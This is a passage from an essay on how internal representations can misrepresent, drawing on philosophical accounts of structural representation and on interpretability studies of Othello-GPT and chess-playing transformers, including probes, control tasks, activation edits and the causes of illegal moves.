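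Facchin (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Predictive Processing*, doubts that this separates detectors from structural representations. Facchin argues that every detector exploits some structural correspondence, and that some detectors also meet the further conditions philosophers place on structural representations, such as offline use and error detection. As Lee and Calder explain the argument, a detector relies at least on a correspondence in time. The strip has to bend when the temperature changes, and rearranging its shapes does not remove this requirement. Facchin concludes that if detectors are not representations, structures that meet the usual definition of a structural representation are not representations either.

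This would change how we diagnose every error in the courier's map, or at least in the map's counterpart inside a brain or a network. The structure could still send the system the wrong way, but it would be a faulty control mechanism with no content that could be false. Facchin gives the example of a neural network that controls a simple robot. The network lets the robot deal skilfully with its surroundings, but Facchin argues that neither its activations, its connections nor the network as a whole represents anything. If Facchin is right, the robot can crash into a wall without misrepresenting it.

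Some philosophers would reject Facchin's starting point. Artiga (2026) calls views "liberal" if they allow detectors to be genuine representations. Critics of these views complain that they make representation trivial. If a thermostat's strip represents the temperature, then a strip that sticks in a warm room misrepresents it, and misrepresentation becomes very common.

Lee and Calder suggest several replies, including that the difference is one of degree. A courier who uses the map relies on ten distances that have to fit together, while the thermostat relies on very little structure. Some cases between a detector and a map would then be borderline, but we could still recognise the clear ones. This seems the best reply, although it means there may be no exact point where misrepresentation begins. To blame an error on an internal map, researchers should show that the system relies on relations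 among many internal states, not just on each state separately.

### Having the job

Cummins ties a representation's target to its function, so on his theory the boundary between poor representation and no representation does not depend on similarity. If the courier's company issues the card as its map of the road, then the accurate map, the damaged maps and the mirror image all have the road as their target, and they differ only in how accurately they represent it.

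This fits cases of gradual decay well. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski describe a system with no senses that copes with a changing environment only by simulating the changes internally. They note that errors in the simulation could go uncorrected until they were catastrophic. As the simulation drifts, its match with the environment might fall slowly from almost perfect to nothing. The simulation's job stays the same throughout, and it would be arbitrary to choose a moment when the system stopped being wrong about its environment and started having no representation of it.

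But a state can have the job of representing without having any content, just as a heart that cannot pump is still a heart because pumping is what it is for. Collins (2009), in *The Nature and Implementation of Representation in Biological Systems*, separates this failure to represent from representing falsely. Suppose the company's printer runs out of ink and the courier receives a blank card. The card still has the job of showing the road, so representation isn't simply absent, but the card has no content to compare with the target.

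Honeybees dance to direct other bees to food. Suppose a bee turns left where it should have turned right. By the rule that normally connects dances with places, its dance now corresponds perfectly to a different place. Collins argues that if we rely on function alone, we can say that the dance failed to do its job, but not that it was false. A false representation needs one element that picks out a thing and another that describes it. For Collins, causal history provides the first and preservation of structure provides the second.

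The courier's map has both elements, because the names pick out the towns and the positions of the dots describe where the towns are. Cummins's distinction between target and content could also supply both for the bee. If the target of the dance is the place where the bee found food and its content is the place it directs other bees to, the wrong turn makes the two differ.

It is harder to explain where the job comes from. A company can give a card a job by issuing it, even if the card has never been accurate. But activations that get their job from training must have matched their target well enough on some earlier occasions to improve the network's predictions, though they don't have to match it when the error occurs. If a trained network's activations completely fail to match a target now, they may be misrepresenting it or not representing it at all, depending on whether they were similar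 enough to it in the past to improve the network's predictions.

### Measuring error between probabilities

Many internal models represent probabilities rather than positions. Kiefer and Hohwy's proposal concerns predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input. On this theory, the brain has a generative model that gives the probability of an input under each hypothesis about its cause. Given an input e, the model implies an exact probability p(h|e) for each hypothesis h. These exact probabilities are often too hard to compute, so the brain uses an easier approximation, q(h).

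Kiefer and Hohwy measure misrepresentation by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(h) log₂ [q(h) / p(h|e)],

which is 0 when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit.

In one of their examples, a dog is either in its pen or out for a walk. Suppose that, after a certain bark, the exact probabilities are 0.8 for the pen and 0.2 for the walk, while the approximation gives 0.4 and 0.6. The divergence is

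0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.2) = −0.40 + 0.95 = 0.55 bits.

This measures only how far the system departs from its own model, which may itself be wrong about dogs. Kiefer and Hohwy therefore add an external measure, KL(p‖c), where c gives the real probabilities. If the dog is in its pen on 90% of the occasions when this bark is heard, the result is

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.1) = −0.14 + 0.20 = 0.06 bits.

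Improving the approximation could reduce the first number to 0 without changing the second. Kiefer and Hohwy expect both to fall over time, because the senses keep supplying evidence that corrects the model. The system can use the internal measure to learn, but only an observer who knows the real probabilities can calculate the external one.

The external measure works only as an average. If the dog is certain to be in its pen on a single afternoon, the real probability of a walk is 0, and the divergence is infinite for any model that assigns a walk a nonzero probability.

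The divergence also doesn't show where misrepresentation ends. A model that gives both hypotheses a probability of 0.5 scores 0.74 bits against the real probabilities, and one that confidently reverses the real probabilities, with 0.1 for the pen and 0.9 for the walk, scores 2.54. A coin with "pen" on one side and "walk" on the other also gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5, so it scores the same 0.74 bits as the undecided model, although it has nothing to do with the dog. We can use the divergence to measure the size of an error once we know that there is a representation.

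A large divergence may not even show that the error is structural. Kiefer and Hohwy reject an older measure by Hinton and Sejnowski, which only compares a model's predicted sensory inputs with the actual ones. Two different arrangements of hidden causes could produce the same inputs, just as the accurate map and its mirror image give the same answers about distance. Kiefer and Hohwy think their measure does better because the probabilities of hypotheses depend on how the model connects them. But Facchin argues that philosophers have not established that generative models are structurally similar to the world. If so, a large divergence would show that a system's estimates are wrong, but not that it has an inaccurate internal map.

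Kiefer and Hohwy accept that their measure leaves no deep difference between ignorance and misrepresentation. Suppose an animal has a single category for dogs and sheep. Putting a sheep in this category seems to be no mistake, as with "cow or horse" in the disjunction problem. But if dogs and sheep typically differ in size, a model that describes them with one bell curve may predict that most are of an intermediate size, when hardly any are. For Kiefer and Hohwy, the crude category misrepresents a world with more structure than the model contains.

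The same reasoning applies to a network at the start of training, when its connections are random and its activations are like the names from the hat. Kiefer and Hohwy think that such a system represents the world only indefinitely at first and that its contents become more definite as it learns. If we reversed the damage to the courier's map by sorting the names a little at a time, there would be no particular step at which the random card became a map. Partway through training, it may be indeterminate whether a network misrepresents something or does not yet represent it. A fully trained network that makes an error in one unusual case does misrepresent that case, if the same kind of activations has already guided it correctly through thousands of others.

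## Reading the board inside Othello-GPT: errors made by the probe

When the chess program built the wrong table, a programmer could inspect it directly. Researchers studying a trained network have to rely on a probe, which can be wrong when the network is right. The clearest example involves Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022, *Emergent World Representations*).

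### The game and the network

Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. The game starts with two discs of each colour on the four centre squares, and black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The player then flips the trapped discs to the player's colour. A player who has no legal move misses a turn, and the game ends when neither player can move.

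A disc never leaves its square, but its colour can change many times. Anyone reading a list of moves can see at once which squares hold discs, but has to replay the game to find their colours.

Othello-GPT is a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It has eight layers, activation vectors of 512 numbers, and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. Li and colleagues generated 20 million games of random legal moves and trained the network to predict each next move. The input did not include the board, the colours or the rules, or even indicate that B4 and C4 are neighbours. The trained network's top prediction is still almost always a legal move.

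### Two sets of labels

To read the board, researchers train a separate probe for each of the 64 squares. Each linear probe has three lists of weights, one for each possible state of the square, so the whole board takes 192 lists.

Li and colleagues labelled each square black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would have been wrong 47% of the time. Their linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time at every layer, only slightly better than the 27–29% error they got from an untrained network. When they used nonlinear probes, which have an extra layer of units between the activations and the answer, the error fell to 1.7% at the seventh layer. They concluded that the network represented the board, but in an essentially nonlinear form.

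In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) went back to linear probes and changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", where "mine" means a disc of the player about to move. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) made the same change with a network they trained themselves. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer.

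| Researchers | Probe | Labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 79.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.3% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nanda and colleagues | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |
| Hazineh and colleagues | Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.8% |
| Hazineh and colleagues | Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.5% |

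The network had a board that a linear probe could read almost perfectly. The earlier errors came from the researchers' labels.

### One position, labelled twice

Letters stand for columns, and numbers stand for rows counted from the top. At the start, white has discs on D4 and E5 and black has discs on D5 and E4. Black plays F5 and turns over the disc on E5. White replies with D6 and turns over the disc on D5.

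| Square | Colour after F5 | Owner after F5 (white to move) | Colour after D6 | Owner after D6 (black to move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E4 | Black | Yours | Black | Mine |
| D5 | Black | Yours | White | Yours |
| D4 | White | Mine | White | Yours |
| D6 | Empty | Empty | White | Yours |

The disc on E4 was not flipped, but its owner label changed, while the disc on D5 changed colour and kept its owner label. Owner labels suit Othello-GPT because it has to predict the moves of both players. With owner labels, a legal move on any turn traps a line of "yours" between two of "mine", whereas with colour labels the network would need one rule for black's turns and another for white's.

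A little algebra shows why the linear probes failed. For a square that holds a disc, let m be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let t be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when mt = 1 and white when mt = −1. Suppose the activations contain m and t as separate quantities. A linear probe can only compute a score of the form

g = am + bt + c

and answer "black" when g is positive. In the two cases where the disc is black, the scores are a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c. In the two cases where it is white, they are a − b + c and −a + b + c, which also add up to 2c. The first sum would have to be positive and the second negative, so no choice of weights gives the right answer every time. A nonlinear probe can compute the product mt. Two linear probes, one for black's turns and one for white's, would also have worked, since t is then constant.

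The probe made these errors, and they were what Cummins calls forced errors. More training data would not have removed them. The size of the error also fits this explanation. A probe can easily read whether a square is occupied, and a linear probe by Nanda and colleagues did so with 98.9% accuracy after only the first step of the first layer. With 53% of squares empty, a probe that always knew which squares were empty and guessed the colour of every disc would be right 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.5 = 76.5% of the time, close to what all three groups found.

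Li and colleagues correctly concluded that the network encodes the board and were mistaken only about the form of the encoding. Nanda and colleagues describe the mistake as "projecting our preconceptions". There is independent evidence that the new labels, "mine" and "yours", match the network's own processing. Both later groups found attention heads, the components that collect information from earlier moves, that attend only to every second move and so follow one player. Changing activations along the "mine" and "yours" directions also changes the predicted moves in the expected way. This agrees with Millikan's view that the correct reading of a representation depends on the part of the system that uses it.

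The new labels could also be wrong, because Nanda and colleagues assigned them by odd and even turns, which match the players only until a player has to pass.

### A probe that works out the answer itself

The nonlinear probes might have succeeded by computing the board themselves. If the activations stored only the list of moves, a powerful enough probe could replay the game to produce the correct board, and researchers would wrongly credit the network with computing it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if activations preserve all the information in the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training data can learn any task from them.

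A nonlinear probe might work out the board by replaying the moves itself. Li and colleagues partly guarded against this by testing nonlinear probes on an untrained network, where they were still wrong about 26% of the time. The probes therefore could not replay the game from just any encoding of the moves. This is good evidence that training the network made the difference, although a trained network might also store the moves in a form that makes replaying easier.

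Hewitt and Liang propose a more direct check. They studied ELMo, an earlier language model, with probes that assigned each word in a sentence one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and used that tag wherever the word appeared. Grammar is no help with this task, so a probe has to memorise the answers. They define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

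A linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and learned random tags with 71.2% accuracy, so its selectivity was 26.0 percentage points. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was 4.5 points. Because the nonlinear probe could memorise random tags almost as well as it could identify parts of speech, its accuracy reveals much less about ELMo. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points.

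In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the less selective nonlinear probe often mislabelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe usually got it right. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the nonlinear probe picked up separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun" and combined them itself.

According to *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), fixing one random tag per word can make a control task trivial and unlike real language, because the best solution is to memorise the tags. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe ranked worst on selectivity, although other tests in the paper favoured it. The paper's explanation is that activations may carry information useful for the control task even when its labels are random. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to be suspicious of a probe, but it doesn't prove that the probe's readings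 are wrong.

The choice of control also depends on which shortcuts are available to the probe. In Othello, the turn number alone gives a good deal of information about the board, because the board fills up as the game goes on. In tests by Nanda and colleagues, guessing the most common state of each square at each turn was right 61.8% of the time. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles a similar problem in language models by shuffling the true labels among activations from the same position in a chain of reasoning. A probe that has learned only the position does no better on the true labels than on the shuffled ones. Researchers could similarly shuffle Othello boards among games at the same turn.

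### What accurate probes leave out

Even a selective probe with 99% accuracy may miss structure, because the relations among the parts matter most in a structural representation. The probe's 192 lists of weights treat every square separately and don't require D4 to be related to D5.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe that has to share information between squares. It learns one vector rₛ for each square and one vector f꜀ for each state (mine, yours or empty). It also learns a linear map that turns the activations into a matrix B, which records which state goes with which square. The score for state c on square s is

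rₛᵀ B f꜀.

This probe reached 99% accuracy with 58% as many parameters as the linear probes. Compressing the linear probes to the same size gave only 85%, so the reduction in parameters came from the division into squares and states.

The square vectors also resembled a board. About 60% of their nearest neighbours were true neighbours on the board, and most of the rest were in the same row, column or diagonal. To see how much of this resemblance came from the probe, Lee and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations, in which they gave every combination of square and state a random vector. The row and column gaps between squares explained 54% of the variation in similarity among the vectors from Othello-GPT and 24% among those from the artificial activations. Some of the resemblance therefore came from the probe and the statistics of the game, but a substantial part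 did not.

A researcher has to know what structure to look for before building such a probe, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that Othello-GPT itself stores the board in this form. Their interventions show that the network uses the decoded states of the squares. To exploit that geometry, the network would also have to use the closeness of neighbouring squares, which the interventions don't test.

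In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and compared their activations with each other, without using board labels. After a suitable mapping, the activations were very similar, which suggests that the models learned a common structure. But this similarity can't show whether one model misread one square.

Sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to rebuild activation vectors from a small number of active features, are another method that needs no labels. One of the first trained on a version of Othello-GPT had only 9 features that accurately identified the state of a square, compared with 180 directions found by probes. All nine distinguished only empty squares from occupied ones. Later adjustments raised the number of accurate features to 33. However, *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) reports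 that sparse autoencoders separate the network's features better than linear probes do, and Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, recovered the board with them. The low early counts reflect the limits of the autoencoders more than those of the network, since probes and interventions had already found the missing directions.

A direction that is good for reading a state may still be poor for changing it. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, edited the activations of a chess network and judged each edit by how much probability the network then gave to legal moves. Edits based on linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, and edits based on sparse autoencoders 41%. They used edits about half as long as the activation vector, because much smaller edits had little or no effect and edits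 more than five times the vector's length made the network output nonsense. An edit may therefore fail only because the researchers chose the wrong size.

### Tracing a wrong reading to its source

Suppose that after black's F5 and white's D6, a probe at the fourth layer reads the disc on D5 as "mine". It is black's turn and the disc is white, so the correct reading is "yours". The mistake matters for the next move:

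| Board | Legal moves for black |
|---|---|
| True board | C3, C4, C5, C6, C7 |
| Board decoded by the probe | C3, C4, C7, D3, D7 |

The easiest check is to retrain the probe several times, with different starting weights and more positions like this one. If the new probes read "yours", the original reading was an unforced error by the probe. If they all repeat the mistake, the labels may be wrong, especially if the errors follow a pattern, such as occurring mostly on one player's turns. Correcting a forced error takes relabelling rather than retraining alone. A control task then shows whether the new probe is merely good at memorising.

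The next comparison is between layers. White has only just turned over the disc on D5, and Li and colleagues found that recent changes are harder to decode. If probes at the fifth and sixth layers read "yours", the network had probably not finished updating the square by the fourth. The last layers may not be the best guide, because Hazineh and colleagues found that probes were most accurate near the end of the network, but that editing the board representation in the last two layers had almost no effect on the network's moves. They also trained a one-layer network whose board representation they could decode fairly well, although its predictions did not depend on it. Comparisons of accuracy between layers need controls too, since in ELMo the first layer gave slightly more accurate readings than the second, but with lower selectivity.

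Researchers can intervene on the activations to test whether the network uses the direction that the probe reads. They can push the activations towards "yours" in one run and "mine" in another, trying several sizes of edit. If the network uses this direction, the first push should favour C5 and C6, and the second D3 and D7. If neither push has any effect at any layer, the probe may be reading something the network does not use.

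The last check is to look at the network's output without editing its activations. Othello-GPT learned from random legal moves, so it should give each legal move here a probability of about one fifth. If C5 and C6 each get about that probability and D3 and D7 get almost none, the output matches the true board, and the probe's wrong reading is not evidence that the network misrepresented D5. The probe may have erred, or it may have read an early or unused state. If the network favours D3 and D7 instead, and pushing the activations towards "yours" restores the probabilities of C5 and C6, that is evidence that the network misrepresented D5.

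We can use the network's output to choose between the two boards only when they allow different moves. Late in the game, many errors about single squares would leave the legal moves unchanged. Nanda and colleagues found that their probes become less accurate at this stage, and they could not tell whether the network has trouble computing the full board or has an easier way to find legal moves. If it has an easier way, it may never have computed the state of a square that the probe reads wrongly, and the wrong reading might then be neither the probe's error nor a misrepresentation.

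## Why Othello-GPT predicts illegal moves

Othello-GPT sometimes predicts illegal moves, which a network that always computed the right board and used it correctly would never do. The error might come from the model's internal board, from the processing that turns the board into moves, or from a shortcut that bypasses the board.

### How often it happens

Li and colleagues counted how often the network's top prediction was illegal in games held out from training. The last column of the table gives the lowest error rate of their nonlinear probes on the same network.

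| Training | Illegal top predictions | Squares misread by the best probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.29% | 25.4% |
| Championship games between people | 5.17% | 9.4% |
| Random legal games | 0.01% | 1.7% |

After training on random games, the network made one error in 10,000 predictions, or about one in every 170 games. Memorised games cannot explain this low error rate. Li and colleagues also trained a network on data that excluded every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was still only 0.02%.

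The championship network made about three errors per game. Its board was also harder to decode, as we would expect if wrong boards cause illegal moves. But it had only about 112,000 games to learn from, compared with 20 million for the network trained on random games, and it was trained to predict strong players' moves. Li and colleagues changed the network's internal representation of one square at a time and measured the effect on the top prediction. In the network trained on random games, the squares with large effects were almost always the ones that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares also affected the prediction, so some of its illegal predictions may come from habits of expert play.

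Cao and colleagues measured the total probability the network assigns to illegal moves, which can be above zero even when its top prediction is legal. They had the network trained on random games generate 1,000 games by sampling each move from its predicted probabilities. The probability of an illegal move rose during the game and reached 7.1% at move 58.

The paper's main text presents 7.1% as the chance of an illegal move at a given point in the game. The appendix defines the curve as the chance of at least one illegal move up to that point, and the generated games support this definition. If a single late move had a 7.1% chance of being illegal, about 60 of the 891 games that were still legal near the end would have contained an illegal move there, but only six had one at any point after that. In total, 115 of the 1,000 games contained an illegal move. A risk of about 0.2% per move would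 be enough to produce that many.

### Three ways to break the rules

Cao and colleagues divide illegal moves into three kinds. The position after black plays F5 and white plays D6 can illustrate them. White has discs on D4, D5 and D6, black has discs on E4, E5 and F5, and it is black's turn.

| Violation | Example | Why black can't play it |
|---|---|---|
| Occupied square | D5 | There is already a disc on D5. |
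| No trapped disc | D7 | The white discs above D7 have no black disc at the other end. |
| Wrong turn | F4 | It traps nothing for black, although white could play it to trap E4. |

The kind of illegal move gives a clue to the cause of the error. The network only needs to track which squares hold discs to rule out D5, but it also needs to track their colours to rule out D7. If it predicts F4, it may represent the discs in the right places but swap "mine" and "yours".

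The list of moves doesn't mark passes, which makes it harder to track whose turn it is. Cao and colleagues left out positions in which the player to move had to pass, so their curve doesn't show how often the network fails to account for a pass.

### Changing the board inside the network

The best evidence that the network's moves depend on its internal board comes from experiments in which Li and colleagues changed that board. They fed the network part of a game and adjusted its activations until their probe classified one square differently. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. If that board had five legal moves, they took the network's top five predictions and counted every illegal move included and every legal move left out.

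If the researchers change D5 from white to black in the position above, Black gains D3 and D7 as legal moves and loses C5 and C6, so a network that ignored the edit would make four errors.

No legal game can reach this altered board, because it has six discs, so the players have made only two moves, and white's move to D6 must have turned over the disc on D5. Li and colleagues ran 1,000 tests on boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 on boards it cannot. Nanda and colleagues later repeated the experiment with linear probes, adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the activations at each layer. The table gives the average number of errors per test.

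| Experiment | Without the edit | With the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, reachable boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, unreachable boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, disc changed to the other player's | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, disc erased | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The unreachable boards matter most because no training game contained one, so the network cannot have learned which moves usually follow them. Its later layers must compute the moves from the states of the squares, whatever those states are. Hazineh and colleagues also changed predicted moves by editing the board representation, and found that their networks begin to use it about halfway through the layers.

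In these experiments the network misrepresents the game. The target of its internal board is the position the moves have produced, but the content is now a different position, and the network predicts moves that would be legal there. If the network got D5 wrong on its own, the same later layers would presumably turn the mistake into the same illegal moves. The experiments show that a wrong board is enough to produce illegal moves, but not that wrong boards cause the illegal moves the network predicts without intervention.

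The network can also restore its representation of the board after an edit. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a disc's colour at the fifth layer, and the probe read the original colour again at the sixth. They had to repeat the edit at each later layer to make it last, because the network was still computing the state of that square from the list of moves.

### Many local rules

A person can follow a game of Othello by updating the board after every move. An eight-layer network has too few steps to replay a 40-move game in this way. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argue that it relies instead on a large collection of rules, each covering a small part of the board. One neuron near the start of the network follows this rule:

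If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 hold discs, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

The rule is a good guess because the opponent made the last move, and a disc placed on A4 will often have trapped the discs beside it. It is wrong when A4 trapped discs in another direction but not B4 and C4. Other rules then usually outweigh it, and the decoded states of B4 and C4 become correct in later layers.

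Other neurons help choose moves. Lin and colleagues counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal. Neurons that each promote a single move identified 75.2% of these patterns almost perfectly. Some neurons respond mainly to the number of moves played, which is useful because corners are never legal in the first few moves and become more likely later.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search by fitting a short decision tree to each neuron, with the states of the squares as its main inputs. In one late layer, these trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They then switched off the neurons for a particular pattern, such as a diagonal that makes H3 legal. The probability the network gave the move fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points when that pattern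 made it legal, compared with 3.1 points when a different pattern did. The network's top predictions remained 99.4% accurate, so other parts of the network must partly duplicate the function of these neurons.

Lin and colleagues think Othello-GPT's local rules compute the board, and Singh and colleagues describe a network that first updates its board and then uses it to find legal moves. The interventions also count against the stronger view that the network has only local rules and no board. Changing the state of one square changes the predictions for all the moves that depend on it, which would not happen if each move had its own rules based directly on the list of moves.

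The main disagreement is about how much of the network's behaviour depends on its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues found signs that some of it doesn't. At each layer, they checked whether their probes read all 64 squares correctly and whether the network's leading predictions were all legal. From about the middle of the game, the predictions were often all legal at an earlier layer than the one where the probes read the whole board correctly, and this became more common towards the end. This supports the idea that the network has an easier way to find legal moves once most of the empty squares are legal. Yet editing the represented board late in the game still changed the predictions, with an average of only 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use both methods.

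### One illegal move, two explanations

The rule about A4 shows how the two accounts differ. Suppose a game begins, with black moving first, E6, D6, C5, B4, C4, F6, C7, C6, B5, C8, A3, A4. This is the position, with ● for black and ○ for white:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ● | | | | | |
| 4 | ○ | ● | ● | ● | ● | |
| 5 | | ○ | ● | ● | ● | |
| 6 | | | ○ | ○ | ○ | ○ |
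| 7 | | | ○ | | | |
| 8 | | | ○ | | | |

White's last move trapped the disc on B5 between A4 and C6. It trapped nothing along row 4, because no white disc is at the other end of the black ones. But the rule's conditions still hold, so the rule pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", although all three belong to black, who moves next. Suppose that later rules correct B4 and D4 but not C4.

| Board | Legal moves for black |
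|---|---|
| True board | A5, A6, B6, B7, B8, D7, E7, F7, G7 |
| B4, C4 and D4 misread as white | A5, B3, B7, B8, C3, D3, D7, E3, E7, F7, G7 |
| Only C4 misread as white | A5, B3, B6, B7, B8, C3, D7, E7, F7, G7 |

Now suppose that the network's top prediction is C3. This is a wrong-turn violation, since white could play there and black can't.

If the network predicted C3 from a shared board representation that had C4 wrong, its other predictions should fit the same board. B3 should have about the same probability as C3, and A6 should have almost none. A probe should decode C4 as "yours" in the layers that guide the predictions. Editing C4 back to "mine" should remove B3 and C3 from the predicted moves and restore A6. This would be a case of misrepresentation and an unforced error.

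If separate rules for each move cause the error, it can be confined to C3. A neuron that promotes C3 might respond to a pattern that merely resembles one that makes C3 legal. B3 would then stay improbable, A6 would keep its probability, and the probe could read every square correctly. Switching off that neuron should fix the error, while editing the model's internal board would be the wrong repair. The model would be using an accurate board incorrectly, or not using it at all if the neuron responded only to something like the number of moves.

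Local rules and misrepresentation are compatible on Lin and colleagues' own account. If the A4 rule's push went uncorrected, the network would represent C4 wrongly, and every later rule that reads C4 would inherit the error. The local rules would then explain the network's error about the board, which would in turn explain why it predicted C3.

### Do wrong boards and illegal moves occur together?

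No published study appears to have collected Othello-GPT's illegal predictions and checked whether an error in the decoded board would explain each one. Lin and colleagues suggest that the illegal predictions may be rare cases that the local rules handle badly, but they left the investigation to future work. Nanda and colleagues came closest when they compared the layers at which the board and the moves become correct, but they didn't examine illegal moves separately.

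The study would not need much new data. Li and colleagues held back almost 3.8 million random games, and at an error rate of 0.01%, the model should make more than 20,000 illegal top predictions on them.

To show that an error in the network's board representation causes an illegal prediction, researchers would have to ask whether the decoded board makes the illegal move legal, and how often an equally wrong board would do so by chance. They would then have to correct the relevant square and see whether the illegal move disappears. Showing that the decoded board is often wrong when the move is illegal would not be enough. Even the best linear probes misread about one square for every four boards, and illegal top predictions are far rarer, so almost all misread boards must accompany a legal prediction. Some of these errors come from the probe, some concern squares that don't affect the top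 move, and some may arise because the network merges boards that allow the same moves.

### Illegal moves supplied by researchers

Cao and colleagues found that the network's activations differ after legal and illegal moves. They took legal games, replaced one move with an illegal one, and trained linear probes on the activations at that move. The probes distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 78% when the probes also classified the kind of violation. It was lowest for moves to occupied squares, although most of these are recognizable in the move list as repeated moves.

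A second method needs no labelled examples. Cao and colleagues measured the distance between the activation vectors at successive moves and found that it is usually shorter than normal when the move is illegal. Given one illegal and one legal move, this measure ranks them correctly about 68% of the time. Processing the activations with a sparse autoencoder raised the figure to about 75%.

These results show that the activations carry information about whether the latest move fits the game so far. This is further evidence that the network learned something like the rules from lists of moves, since its training data contained no illegal moves. But Cao and colleagues did not test whether the network uses this information to predict moves.

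The results also do not show that the network registers its own errors. When a researcher inserts an illegal move, the network has usually tracked the preceding position correctly, so the move conflicts with its internal board. But if the network predicts C3 because it represents C4 incorrectly, C3 fits its internal board, and the activations after C3 is fed back in may look like those after a legal move. If the internal board is correct and only a local rule has failed, the conflict should be visible in the activations. Researchers could therefore help distinguish the two explanations by applying the legality probes to the illegal moves that the network produced on its own in 115 games.

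### Whether the network understands Othello

The philosopher David Freeborn thinks Othello-GPT understands Othello. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026), a system has "systematic understanding" of something if it contains an internal model that tracks real regularities in that thing, stable rules connect the model to the thing, and the system can use the model to predict reliably. Othello-GPT meets these conditions because probes can recover the board from its activations, editing this internal board changes its moves, and its predictions are almost always legal. Understanding of this kind comes in degrees, so an occasional illegal move does not rule it out.

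Freeborn also argues that neural networks typically have a "fractured" understanding, made up of pieces that work in particular circumstances instead of a few general principles. Freeborn regards Othello-GPT as a mild case, mainly because it represents discs as "mine" and "yours", where researchers first looked for black and white. The local rules suggest a more serious fracture, because Othello-GPT seems to have learned many of the patterns for trapping discs separately for each square, while a person who understands how to trap discs can do it anywhere on the board.

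Local neurons alone don't prove this. A commenter on Lin and colleagues' post pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also makes many local checks, although a few lines of code generate them all. The illegal moves could provide better evidence. Every game of Othello has three equivalents, produced by rotating the board 180 degrees or reflecting it across either diagonal. A network that applied one general rule should make the same mistake in all four versions. If it predicts C3 after the game above but predicts legal moves in the other three versions, the error comes from something it learned about one part of the board.

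## Chess models that play illegal moves although the correct board can be decoded

Nobody has yet checked whether Othello-GPT makes illegal moves because its internal board is wrong. Researchers have run a similar check in chess, and many of the illegal moves they found were also illegal on the board they decoded from the network.

### Early chess models

Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, trained a transformer on the move lists of 200,000 chess games. They wrote each move as a starting square followed by a destination, so f1b5 moves whatever stands on f1 to b5. This notation let them test the network without a probe. They gave it a game and the next move's starting square, then checked whether the piece there could legally move to the square the network predicted. In 1,000 test positions, 97.7% of the predictions were legal.

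A network trained on 15,000 games made 168 moves that are impossible for the kind of piece on the starting square, while one trained on 200,000 games made one. Moves blocked by another piece fell only from 48 to 10, and moves that left the player's own king in check from 40 to 12. Toshniwal and colleagues concluded that a network can learn which piece it is moving, but keeping track of all the others remains hard.

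Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two networks on 16 million human games from Lichess. The larger network's moves were legal 99.8% of the time, and linear probes correctly decoded the contents of 99.6% of squares. Karvonen then edited the network's activations to delete a piece it was about to move. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5% to 92.0%. Before the edit, most of the illegal moves moved the missing piece.

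Only 85.4% of the moves after the edit were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% were legal only on the altered one. For example, a queen could move to the square that the edit had emptied. This is good evidence that the network used its internal board to choose moves, and that the edit did more than discourage it from moving the removed piece.

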